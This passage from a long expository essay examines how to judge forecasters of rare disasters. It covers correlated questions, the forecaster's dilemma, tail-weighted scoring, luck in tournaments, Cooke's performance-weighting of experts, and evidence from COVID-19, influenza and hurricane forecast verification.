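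The calculation also multiplies the ratios for separate questions, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 73 questions ask whether each of 73 countries will have a banking crisis next year. One global shock could make twenty of the answers yes, and B would seem to have won overwhelmingly. In a year without a shock, A would seem to have a moderately strong case. In either year, the forecasters have been tested on only one event, the shock. Paleka and colleagues cite the 2024 American presidential election as an event that affected many political and economic questions at once, and expect a pandemic such as COVID-19 to affect almost every question of practical importance.

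Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar test prompts:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of questions in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the design effect. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so it would take about 139 questions to match the information in 73 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, it would take about 248. If 200 questions fall into ten groups of twenty and the correlation is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 19 independent questions. The formula is an approximation for variances, and using the effective number in a likelihood calculation gives only a rough answer.

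Spreading questions over many years helps more than adding questions about the same year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, varying both the forecast date and the outcome date, so that one election or pandemic cannot dominate every test.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened gives the wrong answer, even though disasters carry most of the information. Forecasters judged this way do best by always predicting a disaster.

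Suppose 20 disasters occur in 1,000 cases. An alarmist who says 99% every time has a Brier score of 0.0001 on the 20 disasters (lower is better). Forecaster B, who says 2% every time and is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.96 on them. Over all 1,000 cases, the alarmist scores 0.96 and B scores 0.02.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part. The "extremist" knew it too but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal disappeared when most of the variation was predictable, because a good forecaster then gives high forecasts before most extreme outcomes. Rare catastrophes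 are usually hard to predict, so judging forecasters only on the catastrophes that occurred is especially likely to produce the reversal.

The public often judges forecasters by a single rare event. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers described the economists who had predicted it as superior forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted on appeal.

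Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. For example, a calibration check on every occasion when C gave the event a probability of 10% or more counts C's false alarms as well as successes.

### Scores weighted towards the tail

Multiplying a proper score by a larger weight when the outcome is extreme recreates the dilemma, because forecasters can then improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of extremes. The weight has to depend on the severity threshold being scored, not on the outcome.

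This requires forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most *z*, and let *y* be the actual outcome. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

The term **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise, so the squared part is the Brier score for the question of whether the quantity will exceed *z*. The integral adds up these Brier scores over all levels, using a weight *w*(*z*) chosen in advance. A common choice is 1 above some high level and 0 below it. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) explains, for weather forecasts, that this choice gives no penalty when the forecast and outcome both lie wholly below that level, but penalizes both false alarms and missed extremes. In the simulation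 by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster regained the lead over the extremist under this score, by 0.018 to 0.575 (lower is better). A forecaster who stated the same long-run distribution every time scored 0.019, almost the same as the ideal forecaster.

The table below gives a simplified case with three levels of annual deaths, where the score is the sum of three Brier scores.

| | Forecaster D | Forecaster E |
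|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 1 million deaths | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of more than 2 million deaths | 0.5% | 3% |
| Probability of more than 3 million deaths | 0.1% | 2% |
| Score in a year with few deaths | 0.0001 | 0.0038 |
| Score in a year with 2.5 million deaths | 1.970 | 1.844 |

E scores 0.126 better than D in the disastrous year and 0.0037 worse in each ordinary year, so about 34 ordinary years cancel E's gain from one disaster. If the record contains no disaster, D must score better overall, whatever the true probabilities are.

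Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in a harder test. They drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which large values were fairly common, and compared a forecast that partly allowed for this with one that did not. As they raised the level at which the weighting began, tests based on the twCRPS chose the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. If no outcome in the sample exceeds that level, the forecaster who gave the tail less probability always gets the better score. In several of their tests, the ordinary log score detected the better forecaster at least as reliably as the weighted scores did. Tail weighting keeps forecasters from benefiting by exaggerating the risk, but it cannot make up for a lack of disasters in the record.

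For a yes-or-no disaster, which has a single level, the twCRPS is just the Brier score. MacKay suggests a different proper score for events such as earthquakes: the forecaster receives 1 − *q* in every case, plus the logarithm of *q* if the event happens. This score treats a missed disaster very differently from a false alarm. At the probabilities A and B gave, however, it is almost identical to the log score, so separating A from B would take about as many questions.

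Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can differ greatly in their tails while their expected scores differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, suppose we mix a correct forecast with a distribution that has much more extreme outcomes, and give that distribution a weight of one in a billion. The expected score barely changes, but at sufficiently extreme levels nearly all the probability comes from the added distribution. The theorem applies to the worst outcomes, beyond anything in the record, which may account for much of the expected loss. A 2% forecast of a fixed event can still be tested.

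Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scoring rules together does not avoid this limit. They propose checking calibration in the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and by the forecast amounts when they do. Forecasts that pass the usual calibration tests can fail these. The checks work for daily rainfall, which provides many extremes, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases to compare with the forecasts.

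### The best of many forecasters is partly lucky

So far A has been one of two forecasters, but in practice the decision maker probably noticed A for finishing first among many. The winner of a large tournament usually owes part of the lead to luck.

In an invented tournament, the long-run Brier scores of 100 forecasters average 0.150, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Luck adds random variation of the same size, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 0.014 (the square root of 0.010² + 0.010²). The best of 100 typically finishes 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average, so the winner scores about 0.115, a lead of 0.035. Half of the variance comes from luck, so the expected lead on new questions is half as large, about 0.018. With a quarter as many questions, luck would have a standard deviation of 0.020. The winner's observed lead would grow to 0.056, but only a fifth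 of it would reflect skill, so the expected lead on new questions would fall to 0.011.

Forecasters can win real tournaments by luck. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002. He estimates that it would have taken a margin of about 0.02 to be nearly certain that the winner was the best forecaster, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation study by a Metaculus employee, compared a forecaster who always knew the true probability with one whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. In contests of 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster won about 24% of the time. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one question in fifty had a true probability below 2%.

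A large field makes the problem worse. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. Among the many who were somewhat worse, a few scored higher because they happened to err toward the actual outcomes. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, the winner was more often one of the better ones. Aldous warns that the model ignores correlated errors, which real contestants are likely to have.

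Some contestants also gamble. Paleka and colleagues quote a contest winner who said he had chosen answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. A forecaster who treats a close election as certain, and answers every related question accordingly, will do either very well or very badly, and some of those who guessed right will be at the top of the ranking.

For rare events, luck tends to favour low forecasts. If a tournament includes 20 independent disaster questions, each with a true probability of 2%, there is a 67% chance that no disaster happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% on every question then beats one who correctly said 2% by 0.38 in total log score. A decision maker who picks the winner is therefore more likely to pick someone whose small probabilities are too small. If a disaster does happen, the scores tend to favour probabilities that are too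 high.

### What an ordinary record supports

Forecasting skill tends to last. Aldous quotes research by Mellers and colleagues in which each year's top performers were put into elite teams and stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions on many topics. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which used data from two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, also found that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate, and that allowing for how early people made their forecasts identifies accurate forecasters better than simpler methods do. A long record like this is good evidence that A finds relevant information, weighs it sensibly and changes a forecast when the facts change. Those habits are also useful for forecasting a rare disaster, so they are a reason to listen to A's argument.

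A long record can also establish calibration in the middle range. If A has said 30% on 100 independent questions, the observed frequency will usually be within about nine percentage points of the true one, so a large error would show. If A has said 0.1% on 100 questions and nothing happened, a true rate of 3% would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. The record therefore can't rule out that A's smallest probabilities are thirty times too low. Some AI forecasters limit how close to zero their forecasts can go, so some records contain no forecasts this small. Nobody has yet been able to show that forecasters who are more accurate on short-run questions also give better estimates of long-run risks from AI.

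Breaking the forecast into steps can show how much of it the record covers. Suppose A and B both think there is a 10% chance of a serious accident, but A thinks 1% of such accidents would become catastrophes and B thinks 20% would. Their forecasts of a catastrophe are then 0.1% and 2%. If serious accidents are common enough, A's record may include dozens of questions about them, and those outcomes would help confirm the 10% that A and B agree on. But their forecasts differ by a factor of twenty only because they disagree about how often accidents become catastrophes, and neither has a record on that.

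## Tests of weighting human experts by past performance

When experts have no record on a rare event, an analyst can measure their performance on other questions from their field with known answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988. Analysts have since used the method, called the classical model, to weight experts on nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and ice sheets. They can also use the known answers to compare performance weights with equal weights.

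### How the classical model works

Each expert answers the target questions, which the decision maker cares about, and some calibration questions. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness. The panel's 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, and the correct answer was 200.

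For each quantity, an expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers define four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much as this expert did. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The information score is higher when the expert's intervals are narrower. Doubling it roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

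Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' forecasts in a linear pool.

Suppose forecasters A, B and C take a test of ten questions. About one true answer in ten should fall outside each forecaster's 90% intervals. Suppose also that these misses are split evenly between answers above the interval and answers below it.

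| Forecaster | Answers outside the 90% intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 73% |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 27% |
| C | 6 | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0 |

C's narrow intervals give C a high information score, but C's statistical accuracy is so low that C's weight would be under 1% even without a cutoff. With these weights, the forecasts of 0.1%, 2% and 10% combine to 0.61%, compared with 4.03% under equal weights. Both exceed the 0.5% threshold for buying the precaution. If the analyst raised the cutoff above 0.10, B would also lose all weight. The combined forecast would then be A's 0.1%, which is below the threshold, so the advice would change.

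Performance weighting often relies on a single expert. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and in at least 12 of them the best-scoring weighting gave all the weight to one expert.

### Performance weights against equal weights

The 33 panels took place between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 panels when Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Because that comparison favours performance weights, they also ran a cross-validation, which tests the weights on questions not used to set them.

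They set the weights using about 80% of a panel's calibration questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. A panel with ten questions has 45 possible pairs of test questions, and they averaged the results over all 45. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Each panel's ratio is the performance-weighted forecast's score divided by the equally weighted forecast's score, where a score is statistical accuracy times information. The typical ratio in the table is the geometric mean of these ratios across panels.

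| Test | Panels | Panels in which performance weights won | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions for weights and test | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Separate test questions | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Separate test questions, larger set | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

Testing on separate questions removed much of the apparent advantage of performance weights, but 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The ratio varied widely between panels, from 0.44 to about 7.5 among the first 33. In the panel with the lowest ratio, performance weights had won when tested on the same questions used to set them.

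The gain came from narrower intervals. In the larger set, statistical accuracy on separate test questions averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so 0.43 is respectable. But a decision about a rare disaster depends on how much probability the forecast gives to extreme outcomes, and a narrower forecast usually gives them less. Performance weights can therefore score better in this comparison without being the safer choice for such a decision.

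The evidence about the single best expert is weaker, because Colson and Cooke did not test that expert on questions separate from those used to set the weights. They listed this as future work. When the same questions were used for both setting and testing the weights, the best expert typically scored 1.84 times as high as equal weighting, and performance weighting scored 1.83 times as high as the best expert. In the larger set, performance weighting was tested against equal weighting on separate questions. It typically scored 2.0 times as high in panels where it gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 times as high in the others. This suggests that following one expert can work well when that expert is clearly better than the rest.

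*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compares the methods by the error in their central estimates, as a multiple of the true value. The average error was 6.3 for the expert with the best statistical accuracy in each panel, 3.8 for equal weights and 2.2 for performance weights. But the first figure comes from 40 panels and the other two from a different set of 49, and a few very large errors can dominate such averages.

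How the analyst combines the forecasts can matter more than the weights. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their combined distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as doing so with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining full distributions, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In the *Salmonella* question, the average of the medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

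Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that adding experts can make an average of single-number estimates worse, because very large errors are common enough to keep the average from converging. When experts instead give probability distributions, larger and more diverse panels improve statistical accuracy.

### Criticisms and replies

Bolger and Rowe, who prefer other ways of combining judgments, doubt that a short test can measure lasting differences between experts, according to Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Cooke and colleagues tested this objection by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the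 49 panels, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

Lasting differences between experts can be hard to measure with a few questions. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights from different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. A decision maker facing one catastrophe has to use one particular set of weights, but Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general and not the particular weights in any one panel.

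Early attempts at cross-validation gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights from the others and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights performed better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Another team later found no significant difference across 40 panels.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with coin tosses. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems four times as credible, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The combination then scores poorly on the removed tail because it gave tails too little probability.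 Removing a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way, so the combination does badly every time.

The objection that calibration questions may not resemble the target question is harder to answer. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something peculiar to the calibration questions, the cross-validation results may not extend to the target. They say that finding good calibration questions requires close study of the subject, and that having a specialist in the field on the analyst's team helps greatly. Analysts can rarely check directly whether the results extend to the target, because they turn to experts when nobody can observe the answer in time.

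Another problem for rare events is that the test does not cover the far tail. Experts state nothing beyond their 5th and 95th percentiles, and the statistical accuracy score is the same whether the true answer falls just outside that range or a thousand times beyond it. Two experts with identical percentiles could therefore differ a hundredfold about the chance of a catastrophe and still receive equal weight. A version for yes-or-no events asks experts to place each event in a probability range, often ten percentage points wide, so A's 0.1% and B's 2% would both fall in the lowest range.

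### Volcanoes and nuclear accidents

The classical model was an important aid to decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat between 1995 and 2018. An active volcano suits the method unusually well because scientists can forecast quantities such as the weekly growth of a lava dome, measure the result and learn from it while the danger continues. The volcano observatory's programme produced a lot of data on its experts' performance, but Colson and Cooke left these data out of their cross-validation because their test treats panels as independent and many of the same people served on successive panels. The published success rates therefore exclude one of the method's most prominent uses for a dangerous event.

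The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the model in the 1990s to study how material released in a nuclear accident would spread through the air. Analysts can test experts on this part of the problem because air also carries material in ordinary conditions. The study had 23 calibration questions, more than any of the 33 later panels. Even so, the five experts' weights shifted when Colson and Cooke removed one question at a time. They warn that removing a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. A good score on how material spreads is weak evidence that an expert can estimate how often reactors fail.

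### Results from forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project provides a much larger test, on questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Tetlock and colleagues ran the project, which was one of five research groups in a tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, from 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years.

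The forecasters were well calibrated overall. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and by only 1 point among trained forecasters who worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year. The remaining overconfidence was most noticeable in the most confident forecasts. A client worried about disasters most needs those forecasts to be accurate, because giving a disaster a 0.1% chance means being 99.9% confident that it won't happen. A three-point error is minor in an election forecast, but it is six times the 0.5% threshold.

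The project's superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of participants. They kept their lead in later years, but part of it may have come from working in elite teams, since Moore and colleagues found that teamwork improved accuracy. Their later results therefore don't show how well each would have done alone.

Hanea and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment in the same tournament. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions. In groups of about ten, they made individual estimates, discussed them and then made new estimates anonymously. The researchers put the previous year's best performers in one group without telling them it was special. This group had the best average Brier score in each year it existed, but its lead was not statistically significant. In 2013–14, weighting its members with Cooke's method improved the score slightly, but this improvement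 was also not significant, and the researchers calculated the weights from the same questions they used for the score.

Hanea and colleagues also tested whether more confident forecasters were more accurate, measuring confidence by the width of the range each person gave around a best estimate. They found little sign of this among people who had answered at least 20 questions. An analyst without test results should therefore not weight experts by their confidence instead.

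For each question, the Good Judgment Project combined the forecasts of hundreds of people. Among other methods, it gave older forecasts less weight and extremized the result, moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that averaged probabilities match reality better after extremizing. After two years, the project was so far ahead of the other four groups that the sponsor stopped funding them. Its lead reflects the whole approach, including recruitment, training, teams and the formula, and does not show whether the combined forecast beat the project's best individuals or whether extremizing would help with events whose base rate is far below 50%.

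### When expert probabilities are reliable

Experts in some fields give much better probabilities than experts in others. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, reviewed studies that found weather forecasters, bridge players and interest-rate forecasters well calibrated, and clinical psychologists and maize judges poorly calibrated. They argue that experts need relevant past data, frequent feedback about outcomes, and knowledge of both their subject and the basic laws of probability, and that they should give their estimates in a familiar form. In one experiment, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they stated odds.

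American weather forecasters meet all these conditions. They have extensive data and statistical models, routinely state probabilities and soon learn whether they were right. For some kinds of weather, their judgments were more accurate than the statistical methods available in the 1980s. By contrast, Moore and colleagues note that the political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock, who lacked training, practice and timely feedback, were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field.

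Feedback helps only if people pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet one study found that they were no better than other people at judging how often different hands occur. Actions can also distort feedback. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, gives them poor service and then takes their small tips as proof that he was right. Precautions against disasters cause a similar problem. If engineers repair a reactor after a warning and no accident follows, nobody learns whether the warning was correct.

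Forecasters of rare catastrophes have few relevant past cases to learn from and get almost no feedback. Professional knowledge may not make up for this. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies comparing experts' and the public's judgments of risk, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps can help an analyst see which parts a record covers, but it doesn't necessarily improve calibration. In the research that Wright and colleagues review, probabilities calculated from experts' estimates of the parts were no better calibrated than direct estimates of the whole. If experts give each of three steps half its true probability, multiplying their estimates gives one-eighth of the true probability of the catastrophe.

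Wright and colleagues say that if nobody can check the probabilities against outcomes, the analyst can only check that they are consistent with one another. For example, someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance cannot consistently give only a 5% chance to an accident that must happen first. If C made that mistake, this check would catch it, but A's forecasts could pass the check and still be a hundred times too low.

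## Evidence from disease and weather forecasting services

Public health agencies and weather services learn within days or weeks whether their forecasts were right. They also publish forecasts from single models next to forecasts that combine several models, so anyone can compare the two on the same questions. Because their records include surges of disease and some of the strongest hurricanes ever measured, researchers can also check whether a model that is accurate in ordinary conditions stays accurate in extreme ones.

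### How the disease hubs collect and merge forecasts

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same outcomes from many teams in a common format. In April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to collect forecasts of American deaths from the disease. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the hub added forecasts of reported cases in July for the country, the states, the territories, the District of Columbia and 3,143 counties. Case reports usually arrive sooner after infection than death reports, so case forecasts may give officials more time to act. FluSight, a longer-running CDC project, collects influenza forecasts from many teams in the same way.

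The teams come from universities, government agencies and companies, and some are individuals. Each gives a central estimate for a future week and intervals around it. The hub then combines the teams' estimates, typically by taking their unweighted median. In a master's thesis, *Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, Grimbeck (2026) reports that this simple rule has done best on average in real hubs.

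A median forecast can miss a surge that only one team foresees, because a single outlying forecast has little effect on the median. Suppose five teams forecast hospital admissions and give upper limits of 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 3,000. The median upper limit is 1,050, and it would be the same if the fifth team had said 1,200. Grimbeck still favours the median because the models he tested sometimes made very large errors.

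### How much the disease ensembles gained

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compare the COVID-19 ensemble with its 28 contributing models from April 2020 to November 2021. They divide each forecast's average error in predicting deaths by the error of a naive forecast, which assumes deaths will stay at the latest observed figure.

| Forecast | Error relative to the naive forecast |
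|---|---|
| Median of the 28 models | 0.87 |
| Best single model | 0.67 |
| Ensemble | 0.66 |

The ensemble was 34% better than the naive forecast and the best single model was 33% better, so combining dozens of forecasts gained about one percentage point. The influenza ensemble ranked second in the 2021–22 season and fifth of 17 in 2022–23.

These comparisons put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because nobody knew at the start which model would turn out best. Someone choosing a model without any information would more likely have ended up near the median model's 0.87, and the ensemble's error was about a quarter lower than that. An ensemble can be the best choice even if at least one model beats it every season. In an invented example, three models have these errors over three seasons.

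| | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Model Y | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Model Z | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A user who always switched to the previous season's winner would follow X in season 2 and Y in season 3, with an error of 0.9 both times.

Dudley and Eisenberg blame the small gain on correlated errors. Among selected models that forecast COVID-19 cases, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.60. They then sorted the models into groups by similarity. The average correlation within a group was 0.82 with three groups and 0.91 with four, which suggests that the hub's many contributors supplied only a few distinct kinds of model.

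The formula for equally skilled forecasters, *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, gives a rough estimate of how much correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.60, averaging reduces the error variance to 0.61 of a single model's, and the typical error, which falls with the square root of the variance, to 0.78. The median model's error was 0.87, so the formula predicts an ensemble error of 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. With uncorrelated errors, it would predict 0.16. By this measure, the 28 models carried as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and adding a thousand more of the same kind would have lowered the predicted error only from 0.68 to 0.67. The calculation is approximate because the models were not equally skilled and the correlations come from forecasts of cases, not deaths.

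Dudley and Eisenberg's illustration overstates the loss. They calculate that 28 weak models, each only 5% better than the naive forecast, would have a combined error of 0.03 if their errors were independent. They divide the error by 28, but averaging divides the variance by 28, so the error shrinks only by the square root of 28, to about 0.18. That is still far better than the actual ensemble.

### When another model helps

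The errors are so similar partly because most teams use the same reports of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Only a few have added other information, such as wastewater samples or data on people's movements. Teams also tune each model for its individual accuracy, and hubs rank models by the same standard, so teams have little reason to build a model whose errors differ from the others'.

According to Dudley and Eisenberg, a new model helps an ensemble if it beats the naive forecast and its errors are partly independent of the ensemble's, even if it is not very accurate. Suppose the existing ensemble has an error variance of 1. Averaging it equally with a new model that has the same error variance, and whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the ensemble's, reduces the variance to 0.95. Averaging it equally with a model that has twice the variance but independent errors reduces it to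 0.75.

One proposal is to group similar models, combine the forecasts within each group, and then combine the group forecasts. Suppose eight similar models forecast a 1% chance of a surge and one model of a different kind forecasts 20%. The plain average is 3.1%, while averaging the two groups equally gives 10.5%. If the threshold for opening extra hospital beds is 5%, the grouping changes the decision. It also gives half the weight to a single model, which is sensible only if that model is reasonably good.

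Grouping models by their methods and data requires no estimate of how their errors are correlated. This helps with rare events, because correlations are hard to estimate from a short record and, as Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge, can change over time and between targets.

### Choosing models in advance

A fair test of following the best model requires choosing that model before the outcomes are known. Grimbeck reports that selecting models with good past scores, or giving them more weight, has not consistently beaten the hubs' median. Economists have found a similar pattern, known as the forecast combination puzzle.

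Grimbeck also tested ensembles on simulated outbreaks, using 15 models to forecast hospital admissions one and two weeks ahead. On 324 simulated epidemics in a population like Sweden's, the unweighted median of their forecasts beat both the individual models and the weighted ensembles. On 96 alternative versions of Norway's COVID-19 epidemic, the median was competitive but not clearly better. Weighting helped slightly, and only where the same models did well across different scenarios.

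This supports using the median for a new disease, when no model has a track record yet. But the evidence comes from simulations of one kind of disease, and a real outbreak may depart from the assumptions of the simulator and all 15 models at once.

### Surges and turning points

Influenza forecasts are least reliable when hospital admissions are about to rise quickly, which is when hospitals most need warning. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) checked how often the influenza ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of admissions.

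| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead | Misses four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% | 22.2% |
| Intended | 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the second season, outcomes fell outside the interval for four-week-ahead forecasts more than four times as often as they should have. Almost all the individual models were overconfident too. One possible reason is that the hub had only recently begun to forecast laboratory-confirmed admissions, so the teams had little comparable history for judging their uncertainty.

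An error this large can reverse a decision. Suppose the misses in 2022–23 were split evenly between outcomes above and below the interval. Admissions would then have exceeded the upper limit 11% of the time, while the forecast put the chance at 2.5%. A hospital that prepares when the chance exceeds 5% would have done nothing when it should have prepared.

Coverage was even worse in periods of rapid change. From October 2022 to January 2023, as admissions rose quickly and then peaked, only one entry had coverage above 80%. That entry, which appears from its name to be based on human judgment, did not qualify for the full-season analysis. One success among many entries over a few months could be luck, so it doesn't show that human judgment works better during surges.

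Mathis and colleagues note that COVID-19 death forecasts were systematically too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. A model that is 20% too low on the way up and 20% too high on the way down may have almost no average bias over the whole wave, even though it fails both times officials have to change their response.

Merging the forecasts can't correct this if every model relies on recent reports that don't yet contain the surge.

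### Hurricane forecasts in the 2025 season

Weather services have much longer records and can test models on storms of many strengths. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult physics models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and consensus forecasts, which combine several models. In 2025 they also began using AI models, which learn patterns from past weather. One of these, from Google DeepMind, runs many times for each storm with slight variations, and the NHC scores the average of the runs.

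*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. It scores all the forecasts in each comparison on the same occasions. The HCCA consensus weights models by past performance and corrects their known biases. The European and American models are physics models. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and intensity errors are in knots of wind speed.

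| Average error in 2025 | DeepMind | HCCA consensus | NHC official | European | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead | 66.5 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 173.1 | 162.4 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 87.3 | 121.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 2 days ahead | 12.3 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
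| Atlantic intensity, 5 days ahead | 21.9 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 5 days ahead | 16.7 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

In three-day Atlantic forecasts, the DeepMind model's track error was 24% smaller than the HCCA consensus's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. These are large gains for a single model over an ensemble, and much larger than any the best COVID-19 model achieved. At five days in the Atlantic, however, both the consensus and the official forecast had smaller track errors than the model. At five days in the eastern Pacific, the model was clearly the best on track but clearly behind on intensity.

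The five-day Atlantic comparison uses 59 forecasts from at most about eleven storms. Forecasts of one storm made six hours apart tend to share errors, so a difference of a few miles is weak evidence that one forecaster is better.

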